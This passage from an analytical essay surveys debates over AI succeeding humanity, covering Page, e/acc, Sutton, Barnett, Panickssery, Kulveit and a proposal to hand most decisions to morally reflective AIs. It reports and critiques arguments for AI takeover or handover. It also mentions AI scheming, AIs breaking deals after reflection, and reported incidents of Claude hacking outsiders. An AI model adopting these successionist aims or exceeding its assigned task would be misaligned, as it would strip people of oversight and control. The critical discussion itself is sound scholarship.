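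| Conscious AI | Detailed, and the machines may care about it | Yes | Those that need no human participants | Through culture, or more closely for uploads | Needs energy and repairs, but can adapt |
| Slowly evolving descendants | Lasts while each generation teaches the next | Almost certain | Yes, while they remain interested | Full | Vulnerable to most threats that face us |
| Genetically altered descendants | Lasts while each generation teaches the next | Almost certain | Yes, unless their interests change too much | Full, even if they are a new species | Possibly better than ours, if the design is good |
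| A new species from surviving animals | Only what it finds | Very likely | Only by chance, or with help from a record | None, only distant common ancestors | May take 50 to 100 million years to appear, or never appear |

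## The dispute among technologists and forum writers, 2015 to 2025

Philosophers debated these heirs mostly in journals. A quarrel between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, brought the question to a much wider public. Over the next ten years, AI researchers, bloggers and programmers took sides. Many attached conditions to their views, but people who quoted them often left those conditions out.

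### Page and Musk

Musk described the 2015 quarrel under oath in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. As Musk tells it, Page said that would be fine so long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for objecting. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that Musk has told this story often.

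Musk had reason to tell the story this way, because his case was stronger if he had founded OpenAI out of concern for humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and told the jury that OpenAI existed because of Page's insult.

The physicist Max Tegmark gives a milder account of Page's view. A Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that in Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, Page argues passionately that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page also thinks it would be wrong to restrain digital minds. The essay dates the conversation to 2017, the year the book came out, while other accounts put it in 2015. Tegmark (2017) calls people who welcome this step "digital utopians" and contrasts them with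 the "beneficial-AI movement", whose members think a good outcome will take hard work on safety.

In both accounts Page welcomes digital minds, but only Musk reports him saying that human extinction would be fine. Someone could see digital life as the next step and still expect humans to live alongside it, as fish still live alongside mammals. Page apparently wanted to let the best minds win, which suggests that others would lose, though they would not necessarily die.

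Musk does not expect humans to stay in charge forever either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in testimony he compared AI to a "very smart child" whose parents cannot control it once it grows up but can teach it to be honest and good. He and Page may therefore have disagreed less about AI taking control from humans than about AI replacing them entirely.

### Effective accelerationism

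Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The movement states on its website, "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." The first half of this sentence expresses indifference to substrate, the material a mind runs on. Shiller shared this indifference.

One leading member, who writes as Beff Jezos, appeals to physics. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, he says that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy. He thinks the universe favours futures where this happens more, and that e/acc should help it along. Even if the physics is right, it gives nobody a reason to help, just as a forest fire's rapid release of energy gives nobody a reason to let it burn.

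Jezos does seem to attach a condition. A commenter who had followed his arguments reported that he expected AI to be sentient and would be unhappy with a future without sentience. This condition would rule out the paperclip system, but it fits badly with the second half of the website's sentence, because nobody knows which kinds of mind structure produce experience. The human kind is the only one we can be sure about, so anyone who wants a sentient future has at least one reason to feel some affinity for it.

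### Sutton and the inevitable succession

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards. He gave a talk on AI succession in 2023. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at another event that year that granting advanced AI agents autonomy may one day be desirable and even necessary. In the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton writes that people can view AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and should then embrace it with courage and pride.

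He set out his reasons in a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single point of view on humanity, and people do not agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.

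Sutton concludes that succession by AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. He also says that some of the possible outcomes are bad.

The first step is weaker than it looks, because people can stop doing something without a world government. Countries that agreed on little else agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The fourth step is doubtful for small differences in intelligence. Many of the physicists who designed the atomic bomb were cleverer than the people who decided where to drop it. The step is more convincing for large differences, since chimpanzees have never had much say over what humans do.

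Sutton encourages people to feel good about the change. He says the universe went from dust to stars, then to planets that gave rise to life, and that life is now producing designed things that can design others. Parents can make intelligent children without understanding intelligence, but he expects designers to understand what they make and so be able to improve it. That expectation does not fit current AI very well. Engineers train a large model on data and then have to study it to find out what it has learned, so in some ways they are more like parents than designers. If the new stage is something to be proud of because designers understand what they make, we have not reached it yet.

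Patel accepted all four steps but not the encouragement. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would feel comfortable handing power to future Nazis just because they were our descendants. He suggested giving AI good values, as parents try to do with children whose careers they cannot plan. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to give. He then added his own condition that change should be voluntary.

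This condition is hard to combine with inevitability. If succession will happen whatever anybody wants, people can't prevent it by refusing, and can consent only to how it happens. That could still matter a good deal. Everyone has to stop work eventually, but it is better to choose a retirement date than to be dismissed without notice. Sutton also thinks it rather aggressive to insist that the future go the way one wants, but a laboratory that builds humanity's successors also makes the future go a particular way, for people who never asked it to.

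### Faggella and the worthy successor

In *Joe Carlsmith*, an episode of his podcast The Trajectory, Faggella asks how people should define and create a "worthy successor". Worthiness is a separate condition, since an AI could succeed us without being worthy. The notes to his conversation with London Futurists also raise the question of whether humanity should create an AI with godlike powers, and under what conditions.

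Faggella is less guarded on social media. Kulveit quotes his remark that "dumb apes forever" would be a "dumbass ending for earth life". Most people could agree that it would be a pity if nothing ever improved, but humans might become wiser through education or genetic change, so this is no argument for AI in particular. Faggella also describes a successor as standing above man "as man is above rodents". He means this as praise, but the comparison may worry readers because people poison rodents.

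Faggella's guests have suggested different conditions. The title of his *Martin Rees* gives the astronomer's view as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Consciousness may well be necessary for a worthy successor, but it is not enough, because a cruel machine could be conscious too. It is not obvious why we should step aside even for a kind one, since a family with a spare room can take in a lodger they admire without moving out. Rees's condition is most useful as a reason not to step aside for anything that isn't conscious.

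Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* recounts that the journalist David A. Price calls people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics". He was used to two camps, one that thought AI would be easy to keep in line with human interests and another that feared it would kill everyone. This third camp asked why it would be so bad if AI took over. The label is funny and partly fair, but it obscures how much these people differ. Sutton wants change to be voluntary and Rees wants the successors to be conscious, whereas by Musk's account Page asked only that they survive.

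### What Alexander wants successors to keep

The blogger Scott Alexander first thought that a gap in values separated Page and e/acc from Musk. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he says he could take either side, depending on what the AIs were like. In his optimistic story, they live peacefully beside humans for a while, then set off with some cyborgs to colonise the galaxy. They have political squabbles, build monuments to great robots of the past and make art we might not understand. In the pessimistic story, a paperclip-maximising AI kills everyone and destroys all records of human history, because the records also contain atoms it can use. He expects the default outcome to be somewhere between the two.

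Alexander hopes Page and e/acc are thinking about several things, the first of which is consciousness. Its permanent disappearance might be a total loss. Consciousness may come with any sufficiently advanced information processing, in which case anything clever enough to displace us would have it, or it may come with only a few kinds. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and he sees nothing resembling them in existing AIs.

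He would also be more willing to accept successors if they were clearly separate individuals. Companies already run millions of instances of the same model, but he doubts that a large group of them working together would be more like a nation than a hive mind. If the copies always agreed, voting would not change their decisions.

The third item combines art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Almost any goal requires some science, and even a paperclip-making AI would study physics to make more paperclips. But Alexander suspects that music is a by-product of other features of the human brain, and that other arts may come largely from the urge to show off. If engineers select an AI ruthlessly for success at one task, it may end up without these traits.

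AI systems that write poems and songs do not refute this, because they write them when people ask. They may not write any without requests, and after full replacement nobody would be left to ask. A better test would be to give a group of AIs free time and spare computing power and see what they did, although models trained on human writing might take up poetry only because humans did.

Some people hope to avoid the problem by merging with AI, so that the successors would be partly us. Of his claims, Alexander is most confident that this will not happen by default. Humans have not merged with their swords, cars or laptops, even though surgeons could implant a sword in someone's arm. A calculator implanted in the brain would be little better than a handheld one. He argues that a real merger would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it might no longer be yours. The hybrid would also be at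 a disadvantage against AI alone. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing.

The chess example shows that a hybrid would probably lose a competition against pure AI, but people might merge for other reasons. Someone who gets a cochlear implant wants to hear, and does not need to hear better than a microphone. The people Sauchelli describes, who replace failing organs to stay alive, would have a similar motive. But Alexander is probably right that such people would not run the galaxy, as merging was supposed to let them do.

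Even if the successors had every trait on his list, Alexander would feel some resistance. He imagines scientists detecting an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would want to stop them. He adds that it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

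Williams would have resisted even benevolent aliens, out of loyalty. Alexander objects because he thinks everyone has basic rights to life, liberty and property, and that aliens who ignored those rights would not be as superior as they thought. Alexander's example is therefore an argument only against replacement by force. His objection would not apply if the aliens waited until the last human had died of old age, but Williams's might.

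Alexander ends by arguing that the successors he would be comfortable with will not appear by default, and that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as making an AI we could trust with decisions about humanity's fate. Someone who hopes for good successors therefore has as much reason to slow down and do that work as someone who wants no successors at all.

### Barnett on the case for delay

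Matthew Barnett, the AI researcher, thinks that many people who want to delay AI are favouring their own species without admitting it. He has in mind an argument common among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In his reconstruction, it goes as follows:

1. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of the future, whereas faster progress would only make a good future arrive slightly sooner. Even a small reduction in the risk is therefore worth far more than speed.
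2. AI could cause such a catastrophe, and delaying it would give researchers time to make it safer.
3. Therefore, we should delay AI, even if people now alive have to wait longer for its benefits.

The argument's first step works well for an asteroid that would leave the Earth lifeless. Barnett objects that an AI takeover would be different, because the AIs would survive and could build a civilisation across the galaxy. Someone who counts value impartially has to include the value of that civilisation, and anyone who treats it as worthless has to give a reason. He finds that the argument's supporters rarely do, and concludes that they rely on a preference for the human species as a category.

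Barnett says that everyone dying would be a disaster for the people concerned. He also allows that someone could make a consistent utilitarian case for delay, for instance by arguing that AIs will not be conscious or that misaligned AI will cause immense suffering, but he complains that people seldom make that case. Many effective altruists think that the right computation is enough for consciousness, so it would be awkward for them to assume that advanced AIs will lack it.

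Like Moravec, he compares replacement by AI with one generation replacing another, but he uses the comparison to ask how much of the case for delay remains if we count only living people and not the species. About 68 million people will die each year in the period he considers. If AI could have saved them, a ten-year pause would result in 680 million deaths, or about 8.3% of the world's population. If the pause cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%, each living person's risk of death would fall by one percentage point because AI was safer, but rise by more than eight because it came later.

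The commenter whose earlier estimate Barnett had borrowed agreed that, on those figures, a pause would do more harm than good if future lives were given no value. But he expected a pause to lower the risk by more than one percentage point a year. The calculation also depends heavily on how many lives AI would save and how soon. If AI prevented only a tenth of those deaths during the decade, the pause would lead to the deaths of 0.8% of the population, slightly less than the share it would save in expectation.

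The result changes even more if future people count. The table shows what Barnett's ten-year pause would achieve if an AI catastrophe would kill everyone and replace the human future with an AI one. In the table, the lives of everyone now alive are worth 1 and the human future is worth 1,000, which is an invented figure.

| Value of the AI future compared with the human one | Gain from the pause | Cost of the pause |
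|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.01 | 0.083 |
| Half | 5.01 | 0.083 |
| 99% | 0.11 | 0.083 |
| The same | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 110% | −0.99 | 0.083 |

On these figures, the pause is justified unless the AI future would be worth at least 99.3% as much as ours. Barnett's opponents therefore need to show only that we should expect AI civilisation to be slightly worse than ours, not that it would be worthless, because the future is so large that even a small difference in its value would outweigh the losses from a pause. By the same reasoning, the pause would be a serious mistake if we should expect AI civilisation to be slightly better.

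One commenter made roughly this complaint, saying that Barnett was making a strong claim about how AI and human civilisation compare, offered no evidence for it, and could not shift the burden of proof by calling everyone else speciesist. Barnett replied that the uncertainty is symmetrical, since AI civilisation might turn out much better or much worse than ours, and that we should suspend judgement until we know more. This is a reasonable reply, but it partly supports his opponents, because it gives us a reason to wait for the evidence. Barnett would have to answer that too many people would die in the meantime.

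Another commenter denied that the uncertainty is symmetrical, arguing that people care about many things they cannot fully describe, and that people themselves are the best guide to them. On this view, the next generation will share most of our values because it shares our genes and culture. AIs will probably share far fewer, so the world they make is likely to be worse by our standards. Barnett asked whose standards these were, since his own differ from those of most humans. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the argument sounds. He also pointed out that people will train these AIs on human data, so they will not be a random sample of possible minds.

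The commenter is right that anyone who judges the future has to use some standard, and that Barnett's, the well-being and preferences of sentient beings, is also one that certain humans happen to hold. As another reader noticed, Barnett also draws a line around whose interests count, only further out. Barnett accepts that utilitarianism is arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral point of view, and says he is only working out what it implies. So his argument succeeds against people who claim to be impartial utilitarians, but not against people who, like his first critic, openly say they care about humanity.

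In one reply, the commenters argued that the living have obligations to past generations and to those that will soon follow, and have no right to give away their grandchildren's influence to machines. This argument does not depend on how good the AIs' future would be. Similarly, a trustee who gave a child's inheritance to a deserving stranger would be doing wrong even if the stranger used it better.

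Humanity can also be defended on purely impartial grounds. A comment on Nina Panickssery's essay *Why I am not a successionist* contrasted "Mundane Mandy", who wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies, with "Galaxy-brain Gavin", who is impartial and does not mind what anybody is made of. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* appeals to the Lindy effect, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably last. Humanity comes from a process that led from the primordial soup to modern civilisation, whereas AI has improved mostly because humans improved it, so after a takeover it might stagnate or perish. But this argument credits humanity with the achievements of its ancestors back to the first cells, and if ancestry counts, AI could be credited with the same history plus one more step.

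### Panickssery on endorsement and descent

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Panickssery agrees that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects to AI succession because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she thinks successionists ask people to do something similar on a larger scale. If extinction were nearly inevitable, she would agree that it was worth trying to build a worthy AI successor.

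She does not want humanity to stay as it is. She accepts very gradual improvement if each generation endorses and gives rise to the next, so that no one replaces anyone else at any particular moment. She compares this to the evolution of humans from chimps (strictly, from an ancestor they share with chimps). She then imagines that the chimps had raised llamas for meat, and that the llamas eventually became very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimps and took over the planet.

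The llama story is persuasive, but it changes several things at once. The llamas do not descend from the chimps, the chimps never agreed to anything, and the whole species loses its future in a single generation. We need cases that separate these features to find out which of them matter, so the table adds two cases of our own to Panickssery's.

| Case | Do those replaced endorse it? | Do the heirs descend from them? | Is it gradual? | Panickssery's view |
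|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimps evolve into humans | No | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
| Llamas sterilise the chimps | No | No | No | Unacceptable |
| A computer runs a family's evolution at great speed | Presumably | Yes | Not by the clock, but it skips no generation | Perhaps acceptable |
| Chimps freely name the llamas as heirs and stop having young | Yes | No | No | Not discussed |
| Parents edit their children into a new species all at once | Yes | Yes | No | Not discussed |

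Gradualness seems to matter least. Panickssery says that a fast simulation of her family's evolution might be fine if it had no bugs and everyone in it lived a full and real life. She values each of them for their own sake, not merely as a step towards somebody better. She is also inclined to let a person edit her own genes, one at a time, until she became her own distant descendant, provided she could seriously reflect on each change. In both cases, she wants nobody's life to be skipped and people to have time to reflect. A slow pace usually achieves this, but it is not valuable in itself. The parents who edit their children in one go would be reckless, mainly because they could not know what they were endorsing.

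If the first case is acceptable, endorsement cannot always be essential, because chimps cannot endorse the evolution of humans, but it may still be essential for beings who can give or refuse it. If the chimps could talk, understood the alternatives and freely chose the llamas, the story would lose most of its horror, which came from the sterilisation. Some chimps might still regret that there would be no more chimps, but nobody would have wronged them.

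Descent explains that regret. Panickssery would prefer a future of her own descendants to one of excellent llamas, even if everyone had agreed to the llamas. In her view, whether a change wrongs anybody depends mostly on endorsement, but she chooses between futures mostly by descent. She needs both arguments because successionists sometimes say that replacement would be voluntary and sometimes that it would be better.

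Meeting all three conditions does not guarantee a good result. Suppose each generation gave its children a treatment that weakened every feeling by 1%, because a little less grief seemed kind. The change would be gradual, the heirs would be descendants, and every generation would endorse the next. After 500 generations, less than 1% of the original strength of feeling would remain, an outcome that would have appalled the first generation.

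A commenter objected that we may disapprove of a preference even if it is hardwired. He wrote that he had a hardwired urge to hurt people who opposed him and worked hard to suppress it. Panickssery can answer that her preference for her family does not harm anyone in the way this urge does. The commenter saw a problem with that answer, because a world full of humans might leave no room for sentient AIs who would have enjoyed living in it. He would want to meet any successors first and see whether they gave him the joy he feels when he watches a child play. That possibility is not absurd, since adoptive parents can love children who do not descend from them.

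*Alignment and succession* raises a different problem. If everyone should pursue their own desires, AI researchers may pursue theirs by building powerful AI, the AI may then pursue its own by taking over, and Panickssery has no grounds for complaint. She partly answers this in the comments, where she says that she does not expect strangers to prefer her family to theirs, but does expect them to agree that everybody may prefer their own and that the species should continue. People with very different desires can agree on a rule that protects all of them, as neighbours who hate each other's music can agree on quiet after eleven. Such a rule would forbid the researchers to build something that overrode everyone else's wishes, but it would not persuade the AI.

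### Why successionist ideas spread

In a post of October 2025, Kulveit asks why people come to welcome their own replacement, leaving aside whether they are right. His explanation begins with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Many people who build AI want to think of themselves as good, but they know the argument that AI could be disastrous and are working to make it more powerful. Even people who do not expect a disaster may be sad at the thought of becoming obsolete. Most of us have learned to expect technological progress to make life better, and few want to be on the wrong side of history.

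An idea that removes this discomfort has an advantage. Kulveit compares the process to evolution, since people recombine existing ideas and only a few of the combinations spread. A successful one would let AI builders believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. The ideas available to combine include contempt for humanity, the claim that nobody can stop AIs anyway, and the claim that AIs are our children, which Sutton and Moravec have both made. AI systems may also help these ideas spread, because a chatbot that persuades people it is conscious can win their attention and protection.

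This account is plausible, but Kulveit supports it with quotations, not measurements. He says the discomfort should be stronger the closer people are to the development of advanced AI. This could be tested by comparing engineers at AI laboratories with equally well-informed people who work elsewhere. If he is right, successionism should be more common among the engineers. The two groups need to be equally well informed because knowing more about AI might itself lead engineers to favour AI successors.

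Even if the test came out as Kulveit predicts, it would not show that successionism is false. A woman waiting for a biopsy result badly wants to believe that the lump is harmless, and she would seize on any article that said so. Her fear explains her belief, but only the biopsy can show whether it is true. Ideas opposed to successionism may also spread because people want to believe them. Someone who dreads becoming obsolete has a motive to believe that machines can never feel anything, or that humans are irreplaceable.

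An explanation of this kind can justify changing how much weight we give to other people's opinions. If many engineers would have become successionists whether or not the view was true, the fact that they did is not much evidence for it. But the explanation does not make their arguments any better or worse. Kulveit recognises this, and although he calls successionist ideologies "both false and dangerous", he puts his arguments against them in an appendix.

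Kulveit says that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as though they had shown that the forms likely to happen by default would be good. Alexander also distinguished these two claims. Kulveit also argues that humans are far from the limits of their own wisdom, and that if a much wiser humanity decided to hand over control, this would be very different from losing it in a race between companies. His argument that going extinct would betray the countless generations who struggled to get us here is weaker. Minsky appealed to the same struggles as a reason to build machine heirs, so they probably do not settle much.

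### What the public thinks

Kulveit says most humans want their children to inherit the future, and a commenter on Panickssery's essay thinks it highly likely that most people would not want AI to replace humanity in the foreseeable future. Both are probably right, but neither cites a survey. Barnett suspects that most people care a great deal about themselves and their families and not much about the species. To support this, he imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone now alive enjoys another 100 years in utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens take over the Earth. In the other, everyone lives two hellish years and dies in pain, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first.

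They surely would, but the choice is biased against the species because it sets a century of happiness against two years of misery. A better test would give living people the same 100 good years in both futures and vary only who came next. If most people then chose the humans, that would mean they care about the species to some extent, though perhaps not enough to suffer for it.

The best-known experimental evidence concerns extinction in general. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American public and from British students. They adapted Parfit's comparison, replacing his catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity with one that killed 80%. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, the 80% catastrophe, and one that killed everybody. Those who ranked them in that order, from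 best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Participants who chose the last two found extinction "uniquely bad", meaning that they considered losing the last 20% of people worse than losing the first 80%.

People thought extinction should be prevented, but only about 23% found it uniquely bad in the basic version of the case. That share depended strongly on how the researchers described the case.

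| Version of the question | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% |
| Catastrophe kills animals of one species | 44% |
| People become sterile, and nobody dies early | 47% |
| Researchers ask participants to think about the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Humanity would otherwise have had a utopian future | 77% |

The basic result seems to favour Barnett, because most people were apparently thinking about the deaths. But when nobody died early, about twice as many were especially concerned about the loss of the whole species. The utopian version is the most relevant to successors, since it suggests that people mind extinction more when it prevents a better future. They might mind it less if AI went on to create such a future, or they might have wanted the utopia only for humans. We cannot tell which, because the experiment did not mention heirs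 of any kind.

No poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked a representative sample of the public directly whether AI should replace humanity. A single yes-or-no question would not be very informative, because "replace" could mean anything from a massacre to a gentle decline over a thousand years. A good survey would ask different groups different versions of the question, varying whether the AIs were conscious, whether people had agreed to the change and whether humanity was going to die out anyway. Panickssery would answer differently if humanity was going to die out anyway, and many people might too.

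## Handing over decisions while humans remain

Under control succession, AI systems steer the future while humans go on living, so people who would refuse to be replaced might still accept it. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) is the fullest defence of this idea. It argues that people should eventually let AIs make nearly all high-stakes decisions, provided that the AIs think hard about morality and change their minds when they find better answers. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote it as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.

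### Why anyone would hand over

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AIs could be more virtuous than people, more intelligent, and quicker to decide.
2. Nearly all the value of the future depends on answering a few very hard moral questions correctly.
3. AIs that reflect on these questions are more likely to answer them correctly than people are, or than AIs that simply keep our present values.
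4. It would not be enough for such AIs to advise us, because people would ignore any advice they disliked.
5. The gain would be large enough to outweigh the harm of taking decisions away from humans.
6. Therefore, once the AIs have met certain conditions, we should hand over to them.

Like Shiller, he thinks that engineers could leave out the moral defects evolution gave humans, so he sees much less of a limit on how good an AI could be. He already finds AI models nicer than people. He suspects he would prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI, to those of most presidents if it were coherent enough to do the job. But being kind in conversation takes a chatbot very little effort. We admire a nurse's patience at the end of a double shift because she is tired and wants to go home. A chatbot does not get tired, so its patience is weaker evidence of what it would do with an army.

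He thinks speed matters because rapid technological progress could force people to make huge decisions faster than any human can. But people would need such quick decisions only if they had already let the technology advance that fast, and they could slow it down before considering handing over their decisions.

He makes a fair point that people may ignore advice from AIs. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and most people would probably take no notice if AIs recommended drastic measures to help wild animals. He compares a human veto over wise AIs to a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But the comparison leaves out disagreement about aims, since everyone agrees about the aim in chess. Someone who knows nothing about architecture may still refuse a house without windows, even though he should not overrule his architect about the strength of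 a beam.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that losing power need not be so bad, since we already hand decisions to elected representatives and do not let children vote. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and children get the vote when they grow up. He suggests that an early handover should be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. That would help only if the AIs obeyed the law when it went against them.

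One of his preferred routes is to give digital minds political rights. He expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital and fears that humans would neglect them on an enormous scale, so he thinks human control would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. But if each digital mind had one vote, a company that ran nine billion copies of its model could win every election on Earth. Bentham's Bulldog says that in a world full of digital minds, the only way to prevent a handover is to deny them their rights, but people could also choose not to create so many.

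### What the AIs would have to show first

Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over to present systems. He sets six conditions.

| Condition | What he asks for |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, either from how they behave when they could misbehave or from the study of their inner workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, and some moral views that people do not hold |
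| No lock-in | Willingness to change their values in response to new evidence |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Immense superiority to humans before they take over most decisions |
| Testing | Good decisions in smaller matters, such as running a company, and then a period of deciding important matters together with humans |

The AIs of late 2026 fall well short, judging by what Anthropic has said about its own. *Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats the company's statement that it does not expect Claude to be safe building successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by thezvi, lists complaints by a critic, Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming a misconfiguration, not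 misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, and later walked the letter back. Even if the misconfiguration was to blame, an AI that attacks outsiders because a test was set up badly has gone beyond the job people meant to give it. It fails the testing condition, and its makers cannot yet claim the strong evidence that the alignment condition requires. Ability is much less of an obstacle, since *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Anthropic as saying that Claude had written over 90% of its codebase in September.

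### Three kinds of world

Bentham's Bulldog divides possible futures into three. In an *optimal* world, whoever is in charge uses resources according to the right values. In a *compromise* world, they follow a bargain among reasonable moral views. In an *unguided* world, nobody aims at any particular set of values, much as now. He guesses that a compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than a tenth of the value of a compromise world.

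He expects a good handover to lead to the optimal world if objective moral truths exist, and to a compromise if they don't. He expects an unguided world if humans keep control.

He expects such steep drops because plausible moral theories recommend very different worlds. *Totalism* measures the value of a population by adding up everyone's well-being. *Critical-level* theories count an extra life as an improvement only if its well-being is above a certain level. The table shows three invented ways of using the same resources. With a critical level of 5, each life adds its well-being minus 5.

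| Use of the resources | Total well-being | Value with a critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lives at 1 | 10,000 | −40,000 |
| 10 lives at 10 | 100 | 50 |
| A muddle, with 10 lives at 7 | 70 | 20 |

A totalist values the ten excellent lives at only 1% of the 10,000 mediocre ones, while a critical-level theorist considers the 10,000 mediocre lives a catastrophe. Muddling through is neither the best option nor a disaster on either theory. Having the right theory therefore matters much more for a civilisation that optimises than for one that muddles through, and muddling through gives people some protection against their own moral mistakes.

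If there is no moral truth to find, Bentham's Bulldog would have the AIs decide like a parliament of moral theories, with seats in proportion to the views people would hold after ideal reflection. In his example, totalists get 50% of the seats, critical-level theorists get 20%, and people with a *person-affecting* view, who see no moral reason to create extra happy people, get 30%. Such a parliament might well avoid the 10,000 mediocre lives, because the critical-level members would give up almost anything else to prevent them.

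A failed handover could still be much worse than muddling through under human control. Suppose human control is worth 10, a successful handover 100 and a failed one −100. The chance of success then has to be at least 55% to justify handing over.

### Would reflective AIs find the right values?

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't do much to show that the chance is that high. He thinks the odds are decent, but leaves most of his reasons for a later essay and accepts that moral answers are harder to verify than answers in many other fields.

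His optimism has some merit. Slave owners had a motive to believe that slavery was permissible, and people who eat meat have a motive not to think about the animals. An AI doesn't eat meat, so it would lack that second motive. It could also read all of moral philosophy and notice contradictions that no human would have the patience to find. But AIs might have convenient beliefs of their own. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that a good use of space might be to fill it with happy digital minds, and AIs that agreed would be endorsing a plan that benefits their own kind.

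It would also be hard to tell whether an AI had got the answer right. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. Philosophers can judge whether an argument is original and whether its steps follow, but they cannot check its conclusion against the correct answer, because they have not agreed on one. If an AI reflected for a year and announced that whales matter more than people, that could be a great moral discovery or a mistake. We would find it easier to trust an AI that reached only conclusions we already accept, but we would also gain much less by putting it in charge.

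A good record in business would not settle this either. An AI that had run a company well for ten years would have shown that it understood markets and paid its suppliers, but two AIs with opposite views about population ethics could run the company equally well.

Bentham's Bulldog also proposes that governments hand power to AIs from several companies only if the AIs agree on a plan. This requirement is meant to stop any one company from seizing power, and it might work. The AIs' agreement would be less useful as evidence that the plan was morally right, since the models would probably have learned from much of the same text and could share the same mistakes.

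Some people would not want to follow the AIs even if the AIs were right. An environmentalist, for example, may care about wild places without caring about whatever turns out to be best. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we have reason to do what we would want if we knew more, just as somebody about to drink poison has a reason to stop even if she doesn't know what is in the glass. But she already wants to live, and knowing what is in the glass would only help her do that. Reflection might instead change what she wants. If twenty years in a monastery would make her lose interest in her children, that does not give her a reason to lose interest now.

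He has a better reply, which is close to Hanson's point about descendants. Human values will change anyway unless we lock in our present ones, and we would not be grateful if the ancient Egyptians had locked in theirs. This weakens the case for human control, but it does not show that the AIs' values would be better.

### Sharing out the universe

For those who remain doubtful, Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which humans would have full control of the solar system and a good share of other resources, and AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people care a great deal about what happens on Earth and very little about distant galaxies, which nobody could reach for a very long time.

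Suppose all the resources anyone could reach are divided into 100 equal units. AIs produce 10 points of impartial value from each unit, while humans, who mostly have other aims, produce 1. These numbers are invented. On a human-centred view, value depends on how people fare, including whether they run their own affairs, and even a small share of the universe provides most of that value.

| Share that humans control | Impartial value | Human-centred value |
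|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 910 | 98 |
| 1% | 991 | 95 |
| None | 1,000 | 10 |

If humans keep 1%, an impartial judge loses only 9 points out of a possible 1,000, and a human-centred judge loses 5 out of 100. The human-centred judge still needs a reason to give up anything, and she might have one if humans could not be sure of staying in control without a deal. If refusing meant a 20% chance of ending up with no share, refusal would have an expected value of 82, and she would do better to accept the deal, which is worth 95.

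That assumes the AIs keep the deal. If they might break it and leave humans with nothing, she should accept only if she is at least 85% sure they will keep it.

The AIs might come to think they ought to break the deal, because taking the last 1% from the humans would raise the impartial value from 991 to 1,000. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that change their values in response to good arguments, so nobody could guarantee that they would still respect the deal after 10,000 years of reflection. To make the deal safe, people would have to lock in at least one value, the AIs' commitment to leave humans alone. He could answer that honourable beings keep their promises even when breaking them would do some good. Perhaps they do, but the AIs' respect for promises would also have to survive that reflection.

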